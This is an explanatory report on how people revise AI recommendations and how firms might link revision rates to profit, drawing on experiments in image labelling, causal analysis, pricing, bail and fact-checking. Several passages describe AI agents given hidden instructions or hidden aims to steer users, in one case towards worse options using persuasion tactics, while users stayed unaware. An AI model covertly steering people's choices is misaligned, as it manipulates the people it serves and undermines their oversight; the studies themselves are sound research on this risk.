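*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of newer AI, found a similar trade-off. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more because they couldn't do the work themselves.

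### Reputation: when an evaluator can see who follows the AI

The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) changed the revision rate without changing the AI, the task or what people knew about either. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise 50 blurred images each. For each image, workers picked one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", and then saw an AI's recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could keep their own or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

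Workers received $10, and 30% would be offered double the pay to return. The offers depended partly on scores from a human-resources specialist. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist would see only their accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to score them only on how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

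The revision rates in the table follow from the published switching rates:

| | AI use hidden from the specialist | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, disagreements only | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Kept an answer that contradicted the AI, all images (revision rate) | about 17% | about 21% |
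| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible overrode the AI more often because they worried about how they would look. Workers were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups probably didn't differ in how much they trusted the AI. A manager who saw only the two revision rates could easily conclude that the workers whose use was visible trusted it less.

The extra overrides also reduced accuracy more than the usual ones. Workers would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Compared with that, the group whose AI use was hidden lost about a third of a correct answer per override on average. Making AI use visible led to 4.3 fewer switches to the AI's answer and 2.7 fewer correct answers per 100 images, a loss of about 0.6 correct answers per extra override. This makes sense if the extra overrides came on images where workers were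 unsure and would otherwise have taken the AI's advice.

Workers didn't make up for this by being more careful. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the small difference in first-answer accuracy could easily be due to chance. They were no better at choosing when to switch. Almog simulated randomly reversing 14% of the hidden group's switches. In the simulation, the AI raised that group's accuracy by 20.4 points instead of 23.8, almost exactly the 20.3 points it added in the visible group.

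Almog describes the workers' choice with a simple threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when their confidence in their own answer, $p$, is below the AI's accuracy, $\kappa$. If workers expect a penalty for relying on the AI, they switch only when

$$p < \kappa - \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the expected penalty, measured in accuracy. With $\kappa$ at 85% and $\lambda$ at 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer, even though the AI is more likely to be right. If an employer rewards people for following the AI, $\lambda$ is negative. A worker who is 90% sure may then give up a good answer to look cooperative. In the model, accuracy falls in both cases.

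If a firm reports revision rates to managers, staff who know this may revise more or less often, depending on what they think their manager wants. The workers in Almog's experiment expected the specialist to see heavy AI use as a weakness. When they could choose a quality for their public feedback, 26% of those told that the feedback would also reveal their AI use chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% of those whose AI use was hidden.

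Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to score other workers' records and paid them according to how accurate the people they favoured were. They still marked people down for using the AI, and three extra switches lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Almog also told workers that the specialist already knew they had a good track record, but this made no difference. Some workers said it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

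People can react the same way when no job is at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog gave the same kind of task to 220 people online, who all joined a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew the call would also cover how often they had used the AI compared with other people. They switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Their bonus depended only on accuracy, so avoiding the AI reduced their expected pay.

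### Unnoticed influence: an AI agent with a random preference

In all these experiments, people could see a recommendation and decide what to do with it. But advice from an AI agent, which writes code and carries out analysis on its own, is often mixed in with the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

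Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect something has had. Participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end a programme that advised farmers.

The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to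 argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time in the four analytical choices. In the terms of a revision log, they overrode it 14% of the time. Without the coin flip, that figure would be hard to interpret, because experts and a good agent might agree 86% of the time simply by having the same preferences. But nobody's own preferences can match a coin flip more than half the time, except by luck. If the agent settled a share $s$ of the choices and participants made the rest independently, the agreement rate is

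$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.86$$

which gives $s = 0.72$. The agent's random preference therefore settled roughly 72% of the choices. Participants made the other 28% for themselves, and half of those happened to match the agent.

Some participants took a side before the agent gave its view. They were 53 percentage points more likely to change sides if the agent opposed them than if it agreed.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much weaker effect, which could be due to chance. It moved participants by 17 points, which would put them on the agent's assigned side a little under 60% of the time. A log of final recommendations alone might therefore show a revision rate of about 40% and make the participants look independent. (Some of those cases may not be overrides, since the agent could drop its assigned position.) Yet the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted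 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The earlier choices matter because they determine the estimate behind the recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Suppose the programme raised yield per hectare by 5% but yield per dollar by only 2%. An analyst who accepts the agent's preferred measure will recommend expanding the programme if that measure is yield per hectare, or ending it if it is yield per dollar. In either case, the analyst may feel that the data allowed no other recommendation.

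Participants could correctly recall most of their choices, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may have been unaware of its influence, or they may have found the arguments convincing and seen no reason to mention their source. Either way, a firm that asked them to justify their decisions would have learned little about how the agent had influenced them.

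Trust doesn't explain much in this trial either. Participants who trusted AI less or had more research experience were not reliably less influenced, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, but a group of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for an effect as large as the one on the analytical choices, but it is a reason for more caution about the weaker results.

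Both options were defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake, and the trial can't show that the agent's preferences made the analyses worse. The agent's help with the rest of the work seems to have been valuable. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. Median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. An analyst who copied all the agent's preferences could still have produced better work than one who used no AI.

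Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which one option was better by design, so a shift towards a worse one was clearly harmful. In the experiment, 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. In financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, these advisers shifted people's preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 87% of people called the basic version of these advisers helpful, and 79% said the same of a version that also used known persuasion tactics. The experiment measured stated preferences, and people might have been more careful with their own money.

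### Why embedded advice has no obvious revision rate

Calculating the revision rate requires a list of recommendations and a final decision to compare with each. A firm whose analysts work with an agent usually has neither. Herdagdelen and colleagues had them because they chose the four decisions in advance and assigned the agent a side in each.

Suppose an agent writes a 200-line analysis in one file, and an analyst changes two lines to retitle a chart and correct a variable name. The revision rate is 1% if the firm counts lines and 100% if it counts files. It is zero if the firm counts the four choices that affect the result, such as measuring productivity by yield per hectare. All three figures are correct, but a manager would judge the analyst very differently depending on which one they saw.

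The agent may also make a choice without presenting it as one. If it uses yield per hectare and never mentions the alternative, the analyst has no recommendation to accept or reject. If the analyst then keeps the agent's code, it looks like agreement, but the analyst may not have known there was a choice.

Analysts also influence the agent. If an analyst tells the agent to use yield per dollar, the agent will write code that does so, and the final analysis will match the agent's draft. If adherence is measured by comparing the two in a log, this match would count as adherence even though the agent followed the analyst. When drafts go back and forth several times, it is even harder to tell who made the choices in the final analysis.

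Anthropic has tried a different measure for coding sessions with Claude. An automated classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a session and credits each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This measure doesn't require a separate recommendation, and it distinguishes important choices from trivial ones, such as the wording of a chart title.

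But a share of decisions isn't a revision rate, because a person who makes 70% of the planning decisions may never have disagreed with the agent about any of them. The measure also depends on whether the classifier can tell where a decision came from. If an analyst reads the agent's case for yield per hectare and then types "use yield per hectare", the classifier may attribute the decision to the analyst. Decisions by the trial's participants would be hard to classify, since they often repeated the agent's arguments as their own.

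Even a full record of rejected suggestions can miss some influence. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a person can reject every suggestion from an AI and still end up thinking about different questions. Suppose a manager asks an agent why a coat isn't selling, and it suggests discounts of 10%, 20% and 30%. The manager rejects all three and chooses 15%. The revision rate is 100%, but the agent has shifted the manager's attention to price, and the manager may never ask whether the shop has the wrong sizes in stock.

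## Why revision rates are hard to link to profit, and which study designs can do it

Unlike a team working with an AI agent, a retailer or lender usually has a clear list of recommendations and final decisions, and can look up the profit on each decision. But comparing revisions with profits can give the wrong answer, even about whether the revisions made or lost money.

### How a manager can revise more, earn less and still add profit

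People tend to revise an algorithm's recommendations where it does badly, such as on products with unpredictable demand, and those products often earn less no matter who sets the price. If revised products earn 60 each but would have earned 50 at the recommended prices, each revision gained 10. Yet if the other products earn 100 each, comparing the two groups makes each revision appear to lose 40.

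Comparisons between managers have the same problem. Here, one manager prices plain shirts, which sell steadily, and another prices party dresses, which depend on fashion:

| | Shirts | Dresses |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Profit if the manager followed them all | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Revisions | 50 | 300 |
| Profit added per revision | 20 | 20 |
| Actual profit | 101,000 | 86,000 |

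Each revision adds 20 to profit. But the dress manager makes 250 more revisions and earns 15,000 less, so a line through the two points falls by 60 for each extra revision. If the firm took away the dress manager's right to revise, it would lose 6,000.

A manager's average profit per recommendation is $B + R \times V$, where $B$ is what the average recommendation would have earned without revision, $R$ is the revision rate and $V$ is the average value per revision. Comparing managers helps estimate $V$ only if $B$ is unrelated to $R$, and it rarely is. Comparing each manager's results across months removes lasting differences between products, such as shirts and dresses. But a cold June can still both lower the profit on dresses and prompt more revisions.

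### What the firm's records leave out

When a manager overrides an AI recommendation, the shop sees only the result of the manager's decision. If a coat costs the shop 50 and the manager cuts its price from 100 to 80 and sells 30, the shop makes 900. It would have made the same by selling 18 at full price. The cut therefore raised profit only if the shop would have sold fewer than 18 at full price, which it can't observe.

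Revisions can also affect other products through a shared budget. Zalando's pricing system covers about 900,000 articles in 25 countries, and Gouttes says each country has its own targets for revenue, profit and average discount. If a manager uses 2,000 of a country's discount budget on boots and gains 500, the optimiser may have to cut discounts on sandals by 2,000, and sandals then earn 700 less. A log would show a gain of 500 from the revision, although the firm lost 200.

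Most statistical methods assume that the result in each case depends only on the decision in that case. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) state this assumption openly in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Ignoring links between cases can cause large errors, even in an experiment. In *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, Roemheld and Rao (2023) simulated price tests in which customers switch between similar products. The bias reached 100%, which would make an effect look twice its true size, and their experimental data implied a similarly large bias.

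Profit may also arrive long after the decision. A buyer who orders extra coats in August won't know until the January sale how many are left over. Profit also varies so much between products that even very large tests give imprecise estimates. The 23 tests of Zalando's new campaign pricing covered 6.2 million articles, and each lasted 4 to 10 days, according to Birr and colleagues. The estimated 6% gain in profit could plausibly have been anywhere between 1% and 11%.

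A few extreme products can dominate the average, so *Promotheus* (2022), which describes a markdown system at an online fashion retailer, reports medians in its test against manual pricing. But the median gain can be positive even when total profit falls. If nine products each gain 1 and the tenth loses 50, the median gain is 1 and the firm is 41 worse off.

Finally, the manager may not be trying to maximise profit. A manager whose bonus depends on revenue might cut the price of a bag from 100 to 80. If the bag costs the firm 60 and sales rise from 10 to 15, revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,200 but profit falls from 400 to 300. The value per revision is negative even though the manager judged demand correctly. Better training or a more persuasive algorithm wouldn't help, so the firm would have to change the bonus.

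### Five designs and what each one estimates

| Design | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate revision rates with profit across people | A mixture of the value of revisions and differences in people's work | Revenue and overrides at Zara |
| Compute what the recommendations would have earned | Value per revision, if the model is right about the revised cases | Loan officers in China |
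| Randomise the right to revise | The total effect of letting people revise | Car-parts forecast trial |
| Randomise which revisions take effect | Value per revision among those people propose | Zalando, car-parts removal trial |
| Randomise whether people see a recommendation | The effect of the advice on people's decisions | Bail decisions in Wisconsin |

Correlating revision rates with profit is the cheapest study design but the least informative, for the reasons shown in the shirts and dresses example. A correlation can suggest what to investigate, but a firm shouldn't change anyone's authority to override AI recommendations because of it.

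Using a model to compute the missing profit avoids the comparison between people. But as with Zalando's ranking of overrides, the model lacks the manager's private information, so it can count a good revision as a loss. The method is much safer when later facts show whether a revision was good, as in the inventory game.

Randomising the right to revise needs no such model. If products earn 102 on average where managers may revise and 100 where they may not, the right is worth 2 per product. With a revision rate of 8%, dividing 2 by 0.08 gives an estimate of 25 per revision. This is the instrumental variables method, which McLaughlin and Spiess apply to recommendations. The division is valid only if the right to revise has no effect on products whose recommendations managers don't revise. If managers who can revise also chase late deliveries more actively, 2 is still the correct value of the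 right, but 25 is too high for the value of a revision.

A firm can instead let everyone propose revisions, ignore some at random, and compare the proposals that took effect with those that didn't. This design measures the value per revision most directly. Staff shouldn't know which proposals the firm will ignore, and ideally shouldn't know about the experiment at all, because they might exaggerate their proposals or stop making them. The test also costs money, about 600 if the firm blocks a random tenth of the dress manager's 300 revisions.

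The last design compares people who are given the recommendation with people who aren't. It suits decisions that the law requires a person to make, because a person has the final say in both groups. The experiment has no group in which the recommendation takes effect automatically, so it can't directly measure how much people gain or lose by departing from it.

A test can be only partly randomised. The retailer in *Promotheus* gave half the stock budget for a promotion to its operations team and half to algorithms. Each side picked its own products, so differences between their results could reflect the choice of products as well as the prices. Within the algorithmic half, the retailer randomly chose which products received the extra price optimisation, so comparing products with and without it isolates the effect of the prices.

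### Dilution: why a small revision rate needs a huge sample

If managers revise 7% of items and the other 93% are unaffected, the average effect over all items is 7% of the effect on the revised ones. The number of observations needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse of its square. With equal variance, the comparison over all items therefore needs

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.07}\right)^2 \approx 204$$

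times as many observations.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ items, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of profit per item. If $\sigma$ is 100 and blocking a revision changes profit by 10, a comparison of revised items needs 1,600 per group. Averaged over all items, including those nobody revised, the change is 0.7, so each group needs about 327,000.

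At a revision rate of 7%, a firm must include about 23,000 items per group to obtain 1,600 revised ones. That is about a fourteenth of the 327,000 needed when all items are analyzed, so it is well worth restricting the analysis to revised items.

A firm can limit the comparison to items managers would have revised only if it can identify those items in both groups. Zalando could, because its managers kept proposing discounts for products where the firm blocked them. When a firm takes away the right to revise, managers in that group make no proposals, so the firm has to compare all items, and those nobody would have revised dilute the measured effect. In the car-parts forecast trial, merchants changed about 80% of forecasts, so dilution multiplied the required sample by only 1.6.

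The percentage effect of revisions across all items depends on how important the revised items are, as well as how many there are. Overrides at Zalando covered 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue, so the 38% fall in revenue on the affected listings in the full trial should mean a loss of about 5.7% over the whole range. Huelden and colleagues estimated a loss of 3.7% over the whole range, which wasn't statistically significant even with about five million listings. A reader who saw only that result might conclude that the overrides hardly mattered.

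A firm can reduce the noise by subtracting each product's profit before the test from its profit during the test. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, this cuts the variance, and the required sample, by 60%. Huelden and colleagues used this kind of comparison to reduce noise.

### Bail decisions: randomising who sees the recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses the last of the five designs. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person has to deposit money, known as cash bail, to go free. A risk tool uses the person's age and criminal history to score how likely they are to miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation and analysed 1,891 first arrests.

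The judge departed from the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where it was shown, a revision rate of 24.5%. In the 943 cases where it was hidden, the judge's decision differed from it 284 times, or 30.1%. The adherence rate of 75.5% is therefore weak evidence that the judge relied heavily on the tool, since about 70% of decisions would have matched the recommendation anyway. This comparison is possible only if the log includes the hidden recommendations.

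Measuring the quality of the decisions is harder because only one of the two kinds of mistake is visible. We can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, but not when a judge sets bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have it too, since they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

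Random assignment solves part of the problem. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases such a person, which is visible, or sets unnecessary bail, which isn't. The two numbers must add up to the same total in each group, so

$$\Delta\,\text{unnecessary bail} = -\,\Delta\,\text{correct releases}$$

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 people in each group, the judge without the recommendation releases 190 people who are arrested again and 560 who aren't. With the recommendation, the figures are 175 and 545. The recommendation prevents 15 visible mistakes, but there are also 15 fewer correct releases, so 15 more people must have been given bail unnecessarily. The total number of mistakes is therefore the same in both groups, though nobody knows what that total is.

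In the real experiment, the recommendations didn't significantly reduce the judge's errors, but dilution weakens this as evidence that they don't help. If seeing a recommendation only ever moves the judge towards it, as McLaughlin and Spiess also assume, the recommendations changed about 5.6% of decisions. If 60% of those changes had been right, the error rate would have fallen by only 1.1 percentage points. The 5.6-point change in agreement has a standard error of 2.0 points, so a study of this size could easily miss an improvement that small.

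The same caution applies to the finding of no clear evidence that the judge chose the right recommendations to override. It is a separate question whether the firm, or here the county, would do better by always following the tool. The study didn't test that option, but it can still give limits on the effect.

The limits come from the cases where the judge and the tool disagreed. After seeing the recommendation, the judge released 162 people for whom the tool recommended bail, and set bail for 70 whom it would have released. The later conduct of the 162 is on record. If 70% of them stayed out of trouble, following the tool would have meant about 113 unnecessary bail decisions that the judge avoided. How the other 70 would have behaved if released is unknown, but even if all of them would have stayed out of trouble, following the tool would have led to at least 43 more unnecessary bail decisions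 than the judge made.

Using the actual outcomes, the researchers found that the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail, with no clear difference in the number of released people who were arrested again. So the judge's overrides did some good, although the recommendations didn't clearly improve the judge's decisions. Whether the judge was better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* published in 2025 calculates that the judge deciding alone was clearly preferable to the tool if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't clearly show which was better.

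These interim results cover about 40% of the experiment's cases, and a decision counts as right or wrong only by what the person would do if released. To apply the method, a lender would have to store a recommendation for every application, including those where it hid the recommendation from staff. It would also need the repayment record of every approved loan and the relative cost of a default and a lost customer. The method covers decisions with two options, so it would need extending before a shop could use it for pricing.

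### Fact-checking: comparing people with the AI at each level of confidence

Agarwal and colleagues use a different method for tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known. It starts with an AI that gives calibrated probabilities, so 70% of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true are true. The firm then measures $h(x)$, how often people are right after seeing each probability $x$. Following the AI would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$, so people should decide where $h(x)$ is higher than that, and the AI where it is lower.

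In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 factual statements with the AI's probability on screen. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of another $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI.

On average, departing from the AI made almost no difference, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI's predicted probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

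The revision rate alone can't distinguish cases where revising helps from cases where it hurts, but combining it with accuracy can. Suppose the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Where it is 90% sure, people revise 12 of every 100 answers and end up with 84 correct instead of 90, an average loss of 0.5 correct answers per revision. Where it is 55% sure, they revise 40 of every 100 and end up with 63 correct instead of 55, an average gain of 0.2 per revision. In this example, a firm that wanted fewer bad revisions should start with the cases where the AI is 90% sure, even though people revise those least.

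The researchers used the first-stage results to predict how accurate five arrangements would be, then tested the predictions on new participants:

| Who decides | What the person sees | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise a person | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person | No probability for the statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
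| Always a person | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Always a person | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Always a person | No probability for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were off by at most 1.6 points. Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Once the AI handled the statements for which its confidence was high, showing people its probability for the rest made no clear difference. Most of the benefit came from choosing which statements people should decide.

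The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails when people and the AI draw on the same evidence. The overlap was small in the experiment, but it could be much larger for a loan officer who reads the same credit file as the AI. Even in the experiment, the largest prediction error suggests that the assumption failed slightly. People without AI help did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are easy for people too.

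The participants were members of the public, and the AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, it would still be best to give people some of the statements, though far fewer, but the gain over full automation would be negligible. A firm that measured $h(x)$ could repeat this calculation for each new model without retesting its staff, as long as their skills and the work stayed the same.

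To use the approach, a firm needs the AI's probability for each case, the person's final decision and the correct answer, but not the revision rate. To measure profit rather than accuracy, it would also need to know the profit or loss from each kind of right and wrong decision. For prices, which have no correct answer, the firm would still have to run an experiment.

The inventory game showed that the amount people add to a system's own result is a poor basis for choosing between systems. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that the system's own result can also mislead. For example, one set of recommendations might earn 70 if people follow it exactly and 73 if they revise it. Another set, designed to help people only where they are unsure, might earn 66 if followed exactly but 76 with revisions.

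In an online experiment with 25 hypothetical hiring decisions per person, the best recommendations were based on the assumption that people would follow advice mainly when uncertain. People who received these recommendations did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

### What to record, and what happens when the rate becomes a target

A firm that wants to connect revisions with profit should keep every recommendation, including those that staff never opened, and proposals the firm blocked. For each one, it should record the algorithm's version, the final decision, and the profit the algorithm predicted for both the recommended and the chosen action. A person's reason for a revision is most useful if they write it down before the result is known and make it specific enough for an analyst to check, such as "Zips breaking, six returns this week" rather than "price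 too high".

Studies should measure profit through the end of the season and account for leftover stock. For each decision, they should also record any budget shared with other decisions and the time staff spent on the review.

The most valuable addition to a revision log is a record of proposed revisions that the firm ignored at random. By ignoring a small random share, the firm can continuously estimate the value per revision and notice if a new version of the algorithm turns useful revisions into harmful ones. The loss from blocking good revisions limits how large that share should be.

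There seems to be little direct evidence from firms that set targets for revision rates, but related work gives reason for caution about such targets. In Almog's experiments, which set no targets, people who knew that others would see how often they used the AI followed it less, and their accuracy fell.

A target for the revision rate could also affect the system's design. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that showing people the AI's full probability would make their judgements most accurate, while showing only the answer it recommends would make them follow it most often. A team rewarded for a low revision rate would therefore have a reason to withhold the probability from the people who are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

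Limits on revisions would most restrict the people with the most to correct. If the firm with the shirts and dresses capped revisions at 5%, the shirt manager could carry on as before, but the dress manager would have to give up 250 revisions worth 5,000. A minimum rate, which a firm might set to prove that people are reviewing the algorithm's work, would be even easier to meet, because a manager could change prices by a cent.
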